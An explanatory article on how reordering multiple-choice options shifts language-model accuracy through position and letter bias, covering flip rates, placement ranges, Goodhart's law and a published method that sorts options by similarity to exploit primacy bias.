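# Raising multiple-choice accuracy by reordering options: better task performance or exploitation of a model's position bias

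## Multiple-choice scores, position preferences and Goodhart's law

Option reordering changes the order of the possible answers to a multiple-choice question in a language model's prompt, but not the question, the options or the correct answer. Accuracy can still rise or fall, because many language models tend to favor certain positions in the list or the letters beside the options. A prompt writer can look for the order that gives a model the highest accuracy and report that score. The gain may come from better task performance or from a bias that now happens to favor the correct answers, and we can't tell which from accuracy alone.

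The effect of option order varies considerably between models. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, tested models with 1.7 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). On English questions, they found strong order effects in the small models and much weaker ones in GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4. The effects nearly vanished when a model wrote out extended reasoning before answering.

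### How evaluators read an answer

*Bits or permutations?* (Khan, L and Misri, 2026) uses an item in the usual format. The prompt opens with an instruction to choose the correct answer, followed by a question about which items would be most useful at home during a power failure. The four options, each on its own lettered line, are (A) flashlights with spare batteries, (B) hats and sun cream, (C) raincoats with umbrellas, and (D) jackets and insect spray. The prompt ends with "Answer:" and the model continues from there. The answer key, which lists the correct option for each question, gives flashlights.

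A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. The way to read an answer that needs the least computation is to compare only the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D at that point and take the highest, so the model doesn't have to write anything. Khan and colleagues use this method. Li and colleagues instead let the model write and then find the chosen letter in its text, which is the only option with a commercial model that returns only text.

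The two readings can disagree. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways in which the first token misleads. The model may be about to write a sentence such as "I believe the answer is A", in which case the first-token probabilities of the four letters are not a reliable guide to its answer. Or the first token may be a letter only by accident, as when "A" opens the sentence "A possible answer could be C". The paper's remedy was to start the model's reply with a short phrase announcing an answer, so that a letter became the natural next token. On MMLU, a widely used test of four-option questions in 57 subjects, this raised the measured accuracy of one model, Gemma-2-9B, from 33.9% to 72.1%. Since the model itself had not changed, it could most likely already answer many of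 those questions, and the old reading missed this. A large gain from a change of prompt is therefore not suspicious in itself.

Accuracy is the share of questions on which the model's answer, however the evaluator reads it, matches the key. Blind guessing among four options gives 25% on average. Accuracy doesn't record anything else, including which options the model chose when it was wrong. In *PageRecall* (2026), a system that answers questions from research papers scored 84% on 50 questions, which looked unremarkable, but it answered A 8 times, B 8 times, C 12 times and D 22 times. Unless D was the correct answer far more often than the other options, something besides the content of the options influenced its choices.

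### Position preference and letter preference

A model that answers D too often may favour the letter D or the last place in the list. This distinction goes back to *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), which proposed two hypotheses about why models favour some options. The first is "token bias", where the model gives certain letters more probability in advance, whatever text they label, and the second is "position bias", where it favours options in certain places, such as the first or last. These can more plainly be called letter preference and position preference, and selection bias covers both.

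The power-failure question shows such a preference on a single item. Khan and colleagues used it to test Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, and a copy whose weights they had rounded to 4 bits each, which saves memory but reduces accuracy somewhat. They tested each version on four rotations of the question, in which the option texts move round the list while the letters stay in place.

| Rotation | A | B | C | D | Answer of the 4-bit copy |
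|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | flashlights | hats | raincoats | insect spray | A: right |
| 2 | hats | raincoats | insect spray | flashlights | A: wrong |
| 3 | raincoats | insect spray | flashlights | hats | A: wrong |
| 4 | insect spray | flashlights | hats | raincoats | A: wrong |

The original model chose flashlights all four times, as that option moved from A to D to C to B. The 4-bit copy answered A all four times, so it was right only in the first rotation. An evaluator who saw only that rotation would have marked both models correct and had no reason to think they differed.

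Khan and colleagues picked this item by a fixed rule that selects for this pattern, so it illustrates a mechanism but doesn't show how common that mechanism is. The 4-bit copy also had some information about the answer. When the researchers averaged its probabilities over the four rotations, flashlights got 0.38, against 0.24 for the runner-up. In three of the four rotations, however, the preference for A outweighed that information.

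The item cannot show whether this preference was for the letter A or for the first position, because A comes first in every rotation. Many experiments on option order have the same limitation, since they move the texts but leave the letters in alphabetical order. For instance, *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) put the correct answer in each of the four positions in turn. It found that some models avoided D, and noted that its method could not separate the effect of the letter from that of the position.

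Zheng and colleagues tried two other manipulations to separate letter preference from position preference. They shuffled the letters so that none was tied to one position (a list might run B, D, A, C from top to bottom), and they removed the letters and had the model give the text of its chosen option. To measure bias, they calculated the share of questions the model got right when the correct answer stood at each letter, then took the standard deviation of those shares. A model with no selection bias would score near zero. For GPT-3.5-turbo on MMLU, the standard deviation was 5.5 points with the ordinary list, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 with no letters. Zheng and colleagues concluded that letter preference was a primary cause of the bias, and devised a correction that estimates the preference and divides it out. But position preference did not disappear, since several other models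 kept a marked bias after the letters were removed.

This evidence is weakened because removing the letters also changes how the evaluator reads the answer. The model must write out a whole option, or the evaluator must compare the probabilities of entire option texts. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Selection Biases*, kept the letters. They counted how many answers changed when they reversed the letters but left the texts in place, and how many changed when they reversed the whole list with each letter still attached to its text. For PaLM 2, Gemini Pro and GPT-3.5, order mattered more than letters in 17 of 18 comparisons. On MMLU, for example, GPT-3.5 changed 31.0% of its answers when the order was reversed and 24.2% when the letters were. The Llama 2 models showed no consistent pattern.

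The two teams' results on GPT-3.5 seem to conflict, but the teams used different versions of the model and measured different things. Zheng and colleagues measured how much accuracy varied across the option letters, whereas Wei and colleagues counted changed answers regardless of direction. A model can change many answers without favoring any one letter. The safest reading is that both preferences exist, in proportions that vary by model. An ordinary reordering affects both at once, so a prompt designer can benefit from selection bias without knowing which kind it is.

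### Goodhart's law

The general worry about such a designer is known as Goodhart's law, which comes from monetary economics. In *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) recalls working at the Bank of England around 1970 and finding what looked like a stable statistical relationship between the quantity of money, incomes and interest rates. The Bank used the finding as one argument for lifting direct controls on bank lending and relying on interest rates instead, but the relationship broke down within a couple of years. Goodhart noticed that most developed countries had seen similar failures, and that the measure of money that failed worst was almost always the one the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator. For a 1975 conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia, he turned this into what he calls a "jocular footnote": once a government relies on a statistical regularity for control, the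 regularity will collapse.

The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its best-known wording in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper about the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

In multiple-choice testing, the proxy is measured accuracy on a particular set of questions with the options in a particular order. The target is the ability that accuracy is supposed to indicate, which is picking the correct option because of what the question and the options say, on new questions as well as these. (Strathern's sentence uses "target" for whatever people aim at, which here is the proxy.) According to *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), a benchmark is valid only as long as performance on it correlates with the underlying capability, and optimising for the benchmark weakens that correlation. Ok,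 Park and Lee (2026) point out in *One Bias Score, Two Factors* that multiple-choice benchmarks assume a model's choice depends on what the options say and not on where they appear. The correlation breaks down when a designer tunes the order, because the benchmark assumes that order is irrelevant.

Reordering the options can change a model's score (the proxy) without changing what the model knows (the target). Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 out of 100 questions and answers A on the other 40. If the correct answers are spread evenly over the four letters, A will be right on about 10 of those 40, and the model will score about 70. The same model would score 100 if every correct answer were at A, and 60 if every correct answer were at D. A designer without the answer key can't reliably put every correct answer at A, but can try many orders and keep the best, or guess which option is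 likely to be correct and put it in the position the model favors.

The parallel with Goodhart's case is imperfect. He thought the regularity he had found broke down largely because banks behaved differently under the new rules. A language model does not react to the designer's wish for a higher score, and the score becomes a worse measure of task performance only because of how the designer chooses among option orders. Goodhart's law has several varieties, which differ in how the link between proxy and target fails.

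### Shortcuts and understanding

If a model answers A whenever it is unsure, it will score higher on a test with many correct answers at A, without using what the test is meant to measure. Machine-learning researchers call such a rule a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to more challenging conditions.

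Their toy example also involves position. They trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures arranged in the same way. When the researchers changed the arrangement so that location no longer indicated the answer, its accuracy fell to chance. It had learned to use location instead of shape. The usual test on new examples did not reveal this because those examples had the same arrangement as the training pictures. Distinguishing the two rules required a test in which location did not predict shape.

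In that example, the intended rule is clearly to classify by shape. For multiple-choice questions, the intended rule is to understand the question, and a behavioural definition of understanding is enough for judging reordered prompts, without settling whether language models understand anything. A model shows understanding of a question, in this limited sense, if its choice follows from the content of the question and the options, and stays the same when the prompt changes in ways that preserve that content. Reordering normally preserves it, unless an option reads "both A and B". This standard applies to each question separately, so it is stricter than the ideal stated by Li and colleagues, that overall performance should stay about the same in any order. Overall accuracy can hold steady even when the model gets different questions right in each order.

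Choosing the same option in every order is a necessary sign of understanding, but not a sufficient one. If a model's choice changes with the order, content did not settle the choice, whether because the model ignored it or because two options seemed about equally good. But a model can also choose the same wrong option in every order, or follow a rule such as "choose the longest option", which gives the same result however the options are arranged. Luck is a smaller worry, since independent guesses on a four-option question would be right in all four rotations only once in 256 tries. Even a model that is reliably right may not fully understand the answer. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) kept only the questions that a model answered correctly under every possible order of the options, and found that models might still treat some of the other options as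 partly correct.

By this standard, the original Qwen3-0.6B passes the power-failure question and its 4-bit copy fails it. Yet a designer who has only the 4-bit copy and happens to start from the third rotation can correct its answer by moving the flashlight option to the top of the list. Accuracy then rises although only the order of the options has changed, which raises the question of what improved.

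## How much of a score can depend on option order

Moving the flashlight option could correct the 4-bit copy's answer only because that answer depended on option order. The original model's answer did not, so no rotation could improve or worsen it. Ok and colleagues extend this observation to a whole benchmark and derive exact limits on how much reordering can change a score.

### Stable and flipping questions

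Their method gives the model each question once per rotation of the options, so a four-option question appears four times, with each option once in each position. A question is stable-correct if the model picks the correct option every time, stable-wrong if it picks the same wrong option every time, and flipping if its chosen option changes. The method compares options by content rather than letter, so a question is flipping if the model answers A in all four rotations, because it has chosen four different options.

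Write SC for the stable-correct share of the questions and FL for the flip rate. Now suppose an evaluator shows every question in the rotation that puts its correct option at letter j. Each question has exactly one such rotation. The model gets every stable-correct question right and every stable-wrong question wrong, whatever j is, so only its results on the flipping questions can vary with j. If h_j is the share of flipping questions it gets right when the correct option stands at j, its accuracy is

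A_j = SC + FL × h_j

Suppose that, of 100 four-option questions, 50 are stable-correct, 20 are stable-wrong and 30 are flipping. Suppose also that the model gets 90% of the flipping questions right when the correct option is at A, 50% at B, 40% at C and 20% at D.

| Letter of every correct answer | Stable-correct questions | Flipping questions answered correctly | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 27 of 30 | 77% |
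| B | 50 | 15 of 30 | 65% |
| C | 50 | 12 of 30 | 62% |
| D | 50 | 6 of 30 | 56% |

The model's order-averaged accuracy, the mean of the four accuracies, is 65%. The best and worst placements differ by 21 points, although the model, questions and options are the same. Ok and colleagues call this difference the placement range. They tested 41 open-weight models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on 12 benchmarks, and the placement range averaged 16.7 points on the benchmarks with at least three options. In 15.4% of the pairs of models compared on the same benchmark, the model that was more accurate in one rotation was less accurate in another.

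A designer who can pick a different rotation for each question has more freedom than the table allows, but can still change the score only through the flipping questions. In the example, the score can't fall below 50, because the model always gets the stable-correct questions right, or rise above 80, because it always gets 20 questions wrong. The designer can always reach the lower limit, because only one option is correct, so a model that changes its choice must be wrong in at least one rotation. The upper limit may be unreachable, since a model can switch between two wrong options and never choose the right one.

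A model's accuracy limits how many questions can flip. If a question has K options and flips, the model gets it wrong in at least one of the K rotations, so the flip rate cannot exceed K times the order-averaged error rate. On four-option questions, a model that is 95% accurate can flip on at most 20% of them, and a model that is 99% accurate on at most 4%. For a model at 65%, as in the example, the bound is above 100% and so imposes no limit.

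### Where the changing answers land

Computing h_j requires the answer key. Without one, an evaluator can still count how often the model picks each letter over all questions and rotations. A stable question adds exactly one answer to each letter, because the option the model keeps choosing passes through every position once. Any unevenness in the totals must therefore come from flipping questions. If f_j is letter j's share of all answers and g_j its share of the answers to flipping questions, then

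f_j = (1 − FL) × 1/K + FL × g_j

Subtracting 1/K from both sides leaves f_j − 1/K = FL × (g_j − 1/K). Taking the standard deviation over the letters gives the identity at the centre of Ok and colleagues' paper:

pooled selection-rate standard deviation = flip rate × positional skew

The left-hand side measures how unevenly all the answers are spread across the letters. Positional skew is the same measure for the flipping questions alone. Suppose 40% of the answers to flipping questions in the example are A, 25% are B, 20% are C and 15% are D, which is a skew of 9.4 points. Over all 100 questions, the shares are then 29.5%, 25%, 23.5% and 22%, with a standard deviation of 2.8 points, or 0.3 times 9.4.

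The identity holds for any balanced orders, and it is useful because models with the same bias score can behave very differently. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on PIQA, a two-option test of physical common sense, had nearly the same pooled standard deviation as the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B on LogiQA, a test of logical reading, but their combinations of flip rate and skew were opposite. Distinguishing flip rate from skew also matters for corrections, since some methods mainly reduce the skew and others mainly reduce the flip rate.

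A model's answers can be skewed towards certain letters even when reordering the options cannot raise its score. Suppose a model alternates between two options as the list rotates, so that all its answers land on A and C. If one of those options is correct, the model is right when that option is at A or C and wrong when it is at B or D. If neither is correct, the model is wrong in every rotation, but the skew is the same. In Ok and colleagues' four-option data, the two profiles, g and h, had very similar shapes (a mean cosine similarity of 0.92, where 1 is a perfect match), so the letters a model favours are usually also the letters where it does best.

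### Rotations miss some of the flips

A four-option list has 24 possible orders, and rotation uses only four of them. The flip rate over rotations is therefore a lower bound, because a question that looks stable under rotation may flip in one of the other 20 orders. When Ok and colleagues ran eight of their models under all 24 orders, the average flip rate rose from 37.7% to 47.2%. They also found that about one in ten questions that were stable under rotation flipped under any given alternative balanced set of four orders.

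Khan and colleagues also found that more answers change when more orders are tried. Qwen3-0.6B changed its answer on 42% of questions between one order and another, and on 77% at least once over eight orders. For Qwen3-1.7B, the figures were 28% and 55%.

Bounding a particular method's effect requires the flip rate for the orders that method can produce. If the method only rotates the options, testing the rotations is enough. A method that sorts the options can produce any of the 24 orders, so the larger flip rate, measured across all 24, applies. In the example, if 5 of the 50 stable-correct questions and 3 of the 20 stable-wrong ones flipped under some other order, the limits would widen from 50 and 80 to 45 and 83.

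### Orders chosen with the answer key

Some of the widest published ranges come from early work on GPT-4. In *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023) used the correct answers to reorder the options and recorded the highest and lowest accuracy they could reach. On MMLU's abstract algebra questions, GPT-4 scored 57.0% in the original order and between 27% and 80% after reordering. Its accuracy ranged from 48.3% to 90.1% on high school chemistry, and from 84.2% to 97.3% on a logical deduction test where it scored 92.3% in the original order. InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model, ranged from 2% to 72% on the algebra questions.

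These figures make most sense if the best and worst order could differ from question to question. The low end would then be the share of questions the model got right in every order tried, and the high end would be the share it got right in at least one. On that reading, GPT-4 would have answered 27% of the algebra questions correctly in every order tried, 53% in some orders but not others, and 20% in none. The range is therefore a useful measure of how much its answers depended on option order.

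This result is much weaker evidence of what a prompt designer could gain. The procedure is an oracle, meaning that it consults the answer key before choosing the option order, so even a model that knows nothing can get a high score. On four-option questions, a model that picks at random, independently in each order, will be right in at least one of four rotations on 68% of questions, and in at least one of all 24 orders on 99.9%.

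A real method must order the options without knowing which is correct. Suppose, in the 100-question example, that a ranker (a separate scoring rule that sets the order) puts the correct option at A on 40% of questions and at each of the other letters on 20%. If its successes are unrelated to which questions flip, the expected accuracy is 0.4 × 77 + 0.2 × (65 + 62 + 56), or 67.4%, which is 2.4 points above the order-averaged accuracy. By comparison, the oracle that puts every correct answer at A gains 12 points, and one that picks the best rotation for each question could gain up to 15. Even the 2.4-point gain requires the ranker to have some information about the answer, since random ordering would put the correct option first only 25% of the time. Jiao, Huang and Zhang, in *Embracing Positional Bias in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Permutation Equivariant Neural Networks*, attempt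 this harder task by training a network to propose an order that suits the language model's bias.

### Results on newer models

Li and colleagues measured the placement range by moving the correct answer to A on every MMLU question, then to B, C and D. They did this with four kinds of prompt, in which the model either answered at once or reasoned briefly first, and saw either five worked examples or none. The table gives the gap in points between the best and worst letter for five of the models they tested.

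| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer, five examples | Brief reasoning | Brief reasoning, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

The placement range cannot exceed the flip rate, so Qwen3-1.7B must have flipped on more than half of the questions after seeing the five examples. Li and colleagues suspect the examples caused this, since the correct answers in them may have been unevenly spread over the letters. Larger models usually depended less on placement, but Qwen3-235B depended on it more than Qwen3-32B when it answered directly. GPT-5.2 had its widest range in the condition that helped most other models.

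Some of these models are also more sensitive to option order in other languages than in English. With brief reasoning and no examples, GPT-5.2's range was 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese, while Qwen3-32B's was 2.9 in English and 29.5 in Arabic. The samples in other languages were smaller, at 1,425 questions each, but chance variation in a sample that size is only a point or two. DeepSeek-V4's range was at most 3.4 points in all five languages.

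A model can have a small placement range and still flip many answers, if the flips favour no particular letter. In *A, B, C, or Stable?*, Hanna and Feng (2026) ran four models on every rotation of 1,140 MMLU questions and reported both quantities. The last column below shows the standard deviation of accuracy across the letters, which is the bias measure Zheng and colleagues used.

| Model | Accuracy | Flip rate | Spread of accuracy over letters |
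|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.8% | 20.3% | 2.0 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 22.5% | 0.4 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.3% | 31.2% | 2.3 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.1% | 54.7% | 5.6 points |

By the formula for A_j, this spread equals the flip rate times the spread of h_j, so dividing it by the flip rate shows how strongly the flipping questions favour some letters. The result is about 10 points for GPT-4.1 mini and 2 for Claude Haiku 4.5. More than a fifth of Haiku's answers depended on the rotation, yet a designer who moved every correct answer to Haiku's best letter would gain almost nothing. Similarly, asking Llama-3.1-8B to reason first cut its spread over letters from 5.6 points to 0.8 but barely changed its flip rate, which went from 54.7% to 53.3%.

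Not every flip is due to option order, because commercial models can give different answers to the same prompt. To check for this, Ok and colleagues asked three recent OpenAI models 535 MMLU questions, each in four rotations, and then repeated the first rotation.

| Model | Flip rate over four rotations | Changed when the same order was repeated | Changed between two different orders |
|---|---|---|---|
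| gpt-6.1-sol | 3.6% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 11.6% | 6.2% | 6.7% |
| gpt-6-luna | 34.2% | 16.8% | 21.0% |

The fair comparison is between the last two columns, because each involves two calls per question. gpt-6-luna was the only model whose answers changed more often with reordering than with repetition by a margin that sampling error couldn't explain. For the other two models, nearly all of the apparent order sensitivity could be ordinary variation between calls. Hanna and Feng's flip rates for commercial models may include some of the same variation.

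Noise also complicates the results on the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), a five-option exam in logical reasoning and reading comprehension. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) tested eight reasoning models on 1,037 questions, with the options in their original order and in one shuffled order. Among the six larger models, the share of questions whose answers switched between right and wrong ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5 to 6.2% for QwQ-32B. For two small models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, it was 25% and 30%. Yet the small models' scores hardly changed. The 7-billion-parameter model lost 150 correct answers and gained 158, so its accuracy rose from 56.7% to 57.5%.

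Ku takes the similar numbers of gains and losses as a sign that the small models were answering partly at random and not by position. This result alone cannot show that, because a strong position preference would also produce similar numbers, since a shuffle moves roughly as many correct answers into a favoured position as out of it. Two of Ku's other results are better evidence. The letters the models chose did not differ measurably from an even spread. When Ku gave the small models the same prompt five times, they gave five identical answers on only 35% and 45% of the questions, so many of their answers would have changed without any shuffle. The low percentages for the larger models are limited in a different way, because they leave out switches from one wrong answer to another and cover only two of the 120 possible orders.

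High scores can also hide position bias. Tamba (2026), in *Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects*, tested every option order for each question in five MMLU subjects, using 24,000 calls to gpt-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3. A statistical test could detect position bias only where a model's base accuracy was between about 60% and 95%. Tamba says all frontier models score above that range on standard MMLU, and argues that the absence of a signal there means "not measurable, not unbiased".

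The upper edge of the band agrees with the limit on flips derived earlier. A model with 97% order-averaged accuracy can flip on at most 12% of four-option questions, which leaves little for a test to detect. The lower edge looks less general. Tamba attributes it to a broad effect of processing load that obscures differences between subjects, but other work has found clear selection bias in much weaker models. Khan and colleagues' 4-bit copy of Qwen3-0.6B was right only 35% of the time on their four benchmarks, and more than half of its answers would have had to change letter for it to choose each letter equally often.

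A model that scores 97% on that benchmark can gain at most three points from any reordering, which is reassuring if that score is the only concern. But a hidden position preference matters when the same model is given harder material. *Tampered ML* (2026) asked models to compare a machine-learning research design with a copy containing a planted flaw, and they often preferred the original in one order but not in the other. Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the most visible order effects, yet in the order where it chose correctly, a separate judge model found that 92.0% of its explanations identified the flaw. A flip therefore doesn't mean the model was guessing when it was right, since it may be able to find the relevant reason but fail to use it when the options are swapped.

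When a question has no correct answer, there is no ceiling on how much the choice can depend on option order. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), models choose between policy options in imagined crises. On two-option arms-control scenarios, the GPT model chose the second option in 61.8% of 6,704 answers, while Gemini chose the two positions almost equally often. If each scenario appeared equally often in both orders, the pooling identity implies that GPT's choice changed with the order on at least 24% of them, because an option chosen in both orders would be listed second only half the time. On two-option scenarios about acquiring nuclear weapons, the same GPT model showed no preference for either position. Telling a model to ignore the order of the responses doesn't reliably remove the bias. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) tested eight typed decision models,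 which return a decision instead of free text, as judges and found position bias in all of them, although every prompt included this instruction.

### Why flips gather on close questions

On the flashlight question, the 4-bit copy's preference for A outweighed its information about the answer. Ok and colleagues give a similar case, in which they asked Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, what type of energy a radiator gives off. The model answered A in every rotation. When the correct option, heat, was at B, C and D, the model still gave it probabilities of 0.44, 0.44 and 0.32, while the option at A got 0.56, 0.56 and 0.68.

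Such a preference changes the model's answer only when the content of a question leaves the top options close in probability. Suppose the content makes the correct option 1.2 times as probable as its closest rival, and being at A multiplies an option's odds by 1.5. With the correct option at A, the odds in its favour are 1.8 to 1. With the rival at A, they fall to 0.8 to 1, and the model picks the rival. If the content of another question makes the correct option 20 times as probable, the same preference gives odds of 30 to 1 or about 13 to 1, and the model is right in both cases.

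Ok and colleagues tested whether flips are concentrated on close questions. For each question, they measured the gap between the two highest letter probabilities in the original order. They then calculated the AUC, which here is the probability that a randomly drawn flipping question has a smaller gap than a randomly drawn stable one. An AUC of 0.5 would mean that the gap carries no information about flipping. The median AUC over models and benchmarks was 0.85, and it rose to 0.91 in the most accurate third.

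The gap predicted flips even among questions that a model got wrong in every rotation. It separated those on which the wrong answer moved from those on which it stayed put, with an AUC of 0.76. The relationship therefore can't be explained only by easy questions, on which models tend to be confident and stable because they know the answer. The answer in the original order supplies the gap and also helps to decide whether a question counts as flipping, which could inflate the AUC. Leaving that answer out of the definition of a flip lowered the AUC only to 0.82. A small gap predicts flips well, but as Ok and colleagues acknowledge, these results do not establish that uncertainty inside the model causes them.

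Across whole benchmarks, more accurate results strongly tended to come with lower flip rates (rank correlation −0.95). Part of this is unavoidable, because a model that makes few errors cannot flip often. But with four options, accuracy limits the flip rate only above 75%, and the correlation was still −0.88 for results at or below that level. Positional skew was much more weakly correlated with accuracy (−0.33). A better model may therefore favour certain letters nearly as much as a worse one, but on fewer questions.

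Pezeshkpour and Hruschka conjectured in 2023 that order sensitivity requires both uncertainty between the leading options and a preference for certain positions. They could not read GPT-4's probabilities, so their evidence was indirect. Of the questions on which GPT-4 was sensitive to order, more than 60% also affected InstructGPT, and many had two leading options with similar meanings. One asked what most items in retail stores are even when they are on sale, and offered both "overpriced" and "expensive". In their most direct test, they moved only the correct option and its strongest rival. On CommonsenseQA, a five-option test, putting these two at opposite ends of the list and then swapping them reproduced 63% of GPT-4's full oracle range. On abstract algebra, where the best positions were B and D, the figure was 53%. Much of the effect of order therefore came from the positions of these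 two options.

Adding options makes close questions more common. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) compared the original order with a shuffled one for models that pick an option in a single pass, without writing anything first. As the number of options grew, the models' predictions became less certain and the flip rate rose, from 0.3% to 10.3% in one comparison and from 0.7% to 11.3% in another. These increases occurred even with a method that lowered the flip rate overall.

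This concentration changes the estimate for the ranker in the 100-question example. The gain of 2.4 points assumed that the ranker does equally well on stable and flipping questions, but it has to be right about the close questions to raise accuracy. If it recognises the correct option mainly on easy questions, which the language model already gets right in every order, the score will hardly change.

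## Sorting options by similarity to the question: a deliberate use of the bias

In *Exploiting Primacy Effect To Improve Large Language Models*, Raimondi and Gabbrielli (2025) built a real version of the imaginary ranker in the 100-question example. Their work is the clearest published case of a designer using selection bias on purpose. Without using the answer key, they sorted the options so that those most similar to the question came first, where the models they tested were most likely to choose them. With 150 options per question, accuracy rose by 4 to 12 points.

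### Long lists of labels

The task was intent classification, which means deciding what the writer of a short message wants. The three datasets were HWU, with 54 possible intents, BANKING, with 77, and CLINC, with 150. In the paper's running example, the message is "I need a new PIN." and the correct label is "change PIN". The prompt lists all the labels on numbered lines, then gives the message and asks which label fits it best. Every message in a dataset comes with the same labels, whereas each MMLU question has its own four options.

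Both the prompt and the example resemble those of Wang, Cai and colleagues (2023) in *Primacy Effect of ChatGPT*. They gave gpt-3.5-turbo each message twice, with the labels in two random orders. On the BANKING data, 35.7% of its answers changed, and on a harder test with 42 classes, 87.9% did. The model favoured labels near the start of the list, which psychologists call a primacy effect in people. A BERT classifier (an older kind of language model, trained separately for each dataset) never changed its answer, because it doesn't read a list of labels. Wang and colleagues regarded the primacy effect as a defect and called for ways to reduce it.

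Raimondi and Gabbrielli first measured the effect more finely by moving the correct label through every position in the list and recording the share of messages the model got right at each one. This share is the A_j of the previous section, with j running up to 150 instead of 4. Measuring it on their 3,750 CLINC messages takes 562,500 prompts per model. They tested four models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, each in a pretrained version, trained only to predict text, and a tuned version, trained further to follow instructions or satisfy human raters.

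Accuracy was generally highest when the correct label was near the top of the list. In the tuned Llama-3-8B, this effect was stronger with CLINC's 150 labels than with HWU's 54. The two datasets differ in more than the number of labels, but *Overwhelmed by Choice* (Lin, Seth and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern when the list grew from 5 options to 160 within a single task. Llama-3.1-8B chose the correct option less often the later it appeared, and the drop was larger in longer lists.

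Like many tests of option order, this one cannot separate a preference for certain positions from a preference for certain labels (here, low numbers), but other work suggests that position matters by itself. In *When the Judge Acts* (2026), a Qwen model choosing among images still picked the first one in 51.8% of calls after the researchers replaced the letter labels with arbitrary codes, compared with the 27.8% expected if its choices were spread evenly.

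### How the ranker scores an option

A language model represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. The cosine of two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular, and tokens with related meanings tend to have higher cosines. Raimondi and Gabbrielli took every pair made of one token from the option and one from the message, and averaged the cosines:

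Sim(O, Q) = (sum of cos(o, q) over all pairs) / (|O| × |Q|)

Here O is the option, Q is the message, and |O| and |Q| are their token counts. The ranker then lists the options from highest to lowest score.

Suppose that every word and full stop is one token, identical tokens have a cosine of 1, and all other pairs have a cosine of 0.1. "I need a new PIN." has six tokens and "change PIN" has two, which makes 12 pairs, one of them a match. The score is (1 + 11 × 0.1)/12, or 0.175. "Card arrival" shares no token with the message and scores 0.1, so "change PIN" goes above it. But if the customer writes "I forgot my code.", "change PIN" scores only 0.1, while "activate my card" scores 0.16 because of the word "my". Real vectors would probably give "code" and "PIN" a higher cosine than two unrelated words, but averaging over all pairs still gives an unimportant word as much weight as the word that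 determines the answer.

The average also favours some labels regardless of the message. It equals the dot product of the option's mean vector and the message's mean vector, after every token vector is scaled to length 1. The mean of several dissimilar vectors of length 1 is shorter than 1, so a long label with varied words tends to score lower than a short one.

Because the ranker uses each model's own token vectors, it orders the labels differently for different models. The table shows how often the ranker put the correct label first or in the top ten for two tuned models, alongside the rates expected from a random order.

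| Dataset | Ranker's vectors | Correct label first | By chance | Correct label in top ten | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC (150 labels) | Llama-3-8B | 10.16% | 0.67% | 33.97% | 6.7% |
| CLINC (150 labels) | Mistral-7B | 17.72% | 0.67% | 42.12% | 6.7% |
| BANKING (77 labels) | Llama-3-8B | 9.24% | 1.3% | 46.54% | 13.0% |
| BANKING (77 labels) | Mistral-7B | 21.40% | 1.3% | 62.47% | 13.0% |
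| HWU (54 labels) | Llama-3-8B | 12.00% | 1.9% | 30.27% | 18.5% |
| HWU (54 labels) | Mistral-7B | 29.94% | 1.9% | 47.15% | 18.5% |

The ranker clearly provides information about the answer, but it would make a poor classifier by itself. Its top label alone would be correct for 10% or 18% of CLINC messages, while the two language models were correct for 37% and 39% when given the unsorted list.

### Accuracy with the sorted list

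Raimondi and Gabbrielli compared three label orders on CLINC: unsorted, sorted, and with the correct label always first. They present the last, an oracle, as the most their method could achieve.

| Model | Unsorted | Sorted | Correct label first | Gain from sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, pretrained | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 4 points |
| Llama-2-13B, pretrained | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.46 | 8 points |
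| Llama-3-8B, pretrained | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 7 points |
| Mistral-7B, pretrained | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 12 points |
| Llama-2-7B, tuned | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 7 points |
| Llama-2-13B, tuned | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 11 points |
| Llama-3-8B, tuned | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 12 points |
| Mistral-7B, tuned | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 11 points |

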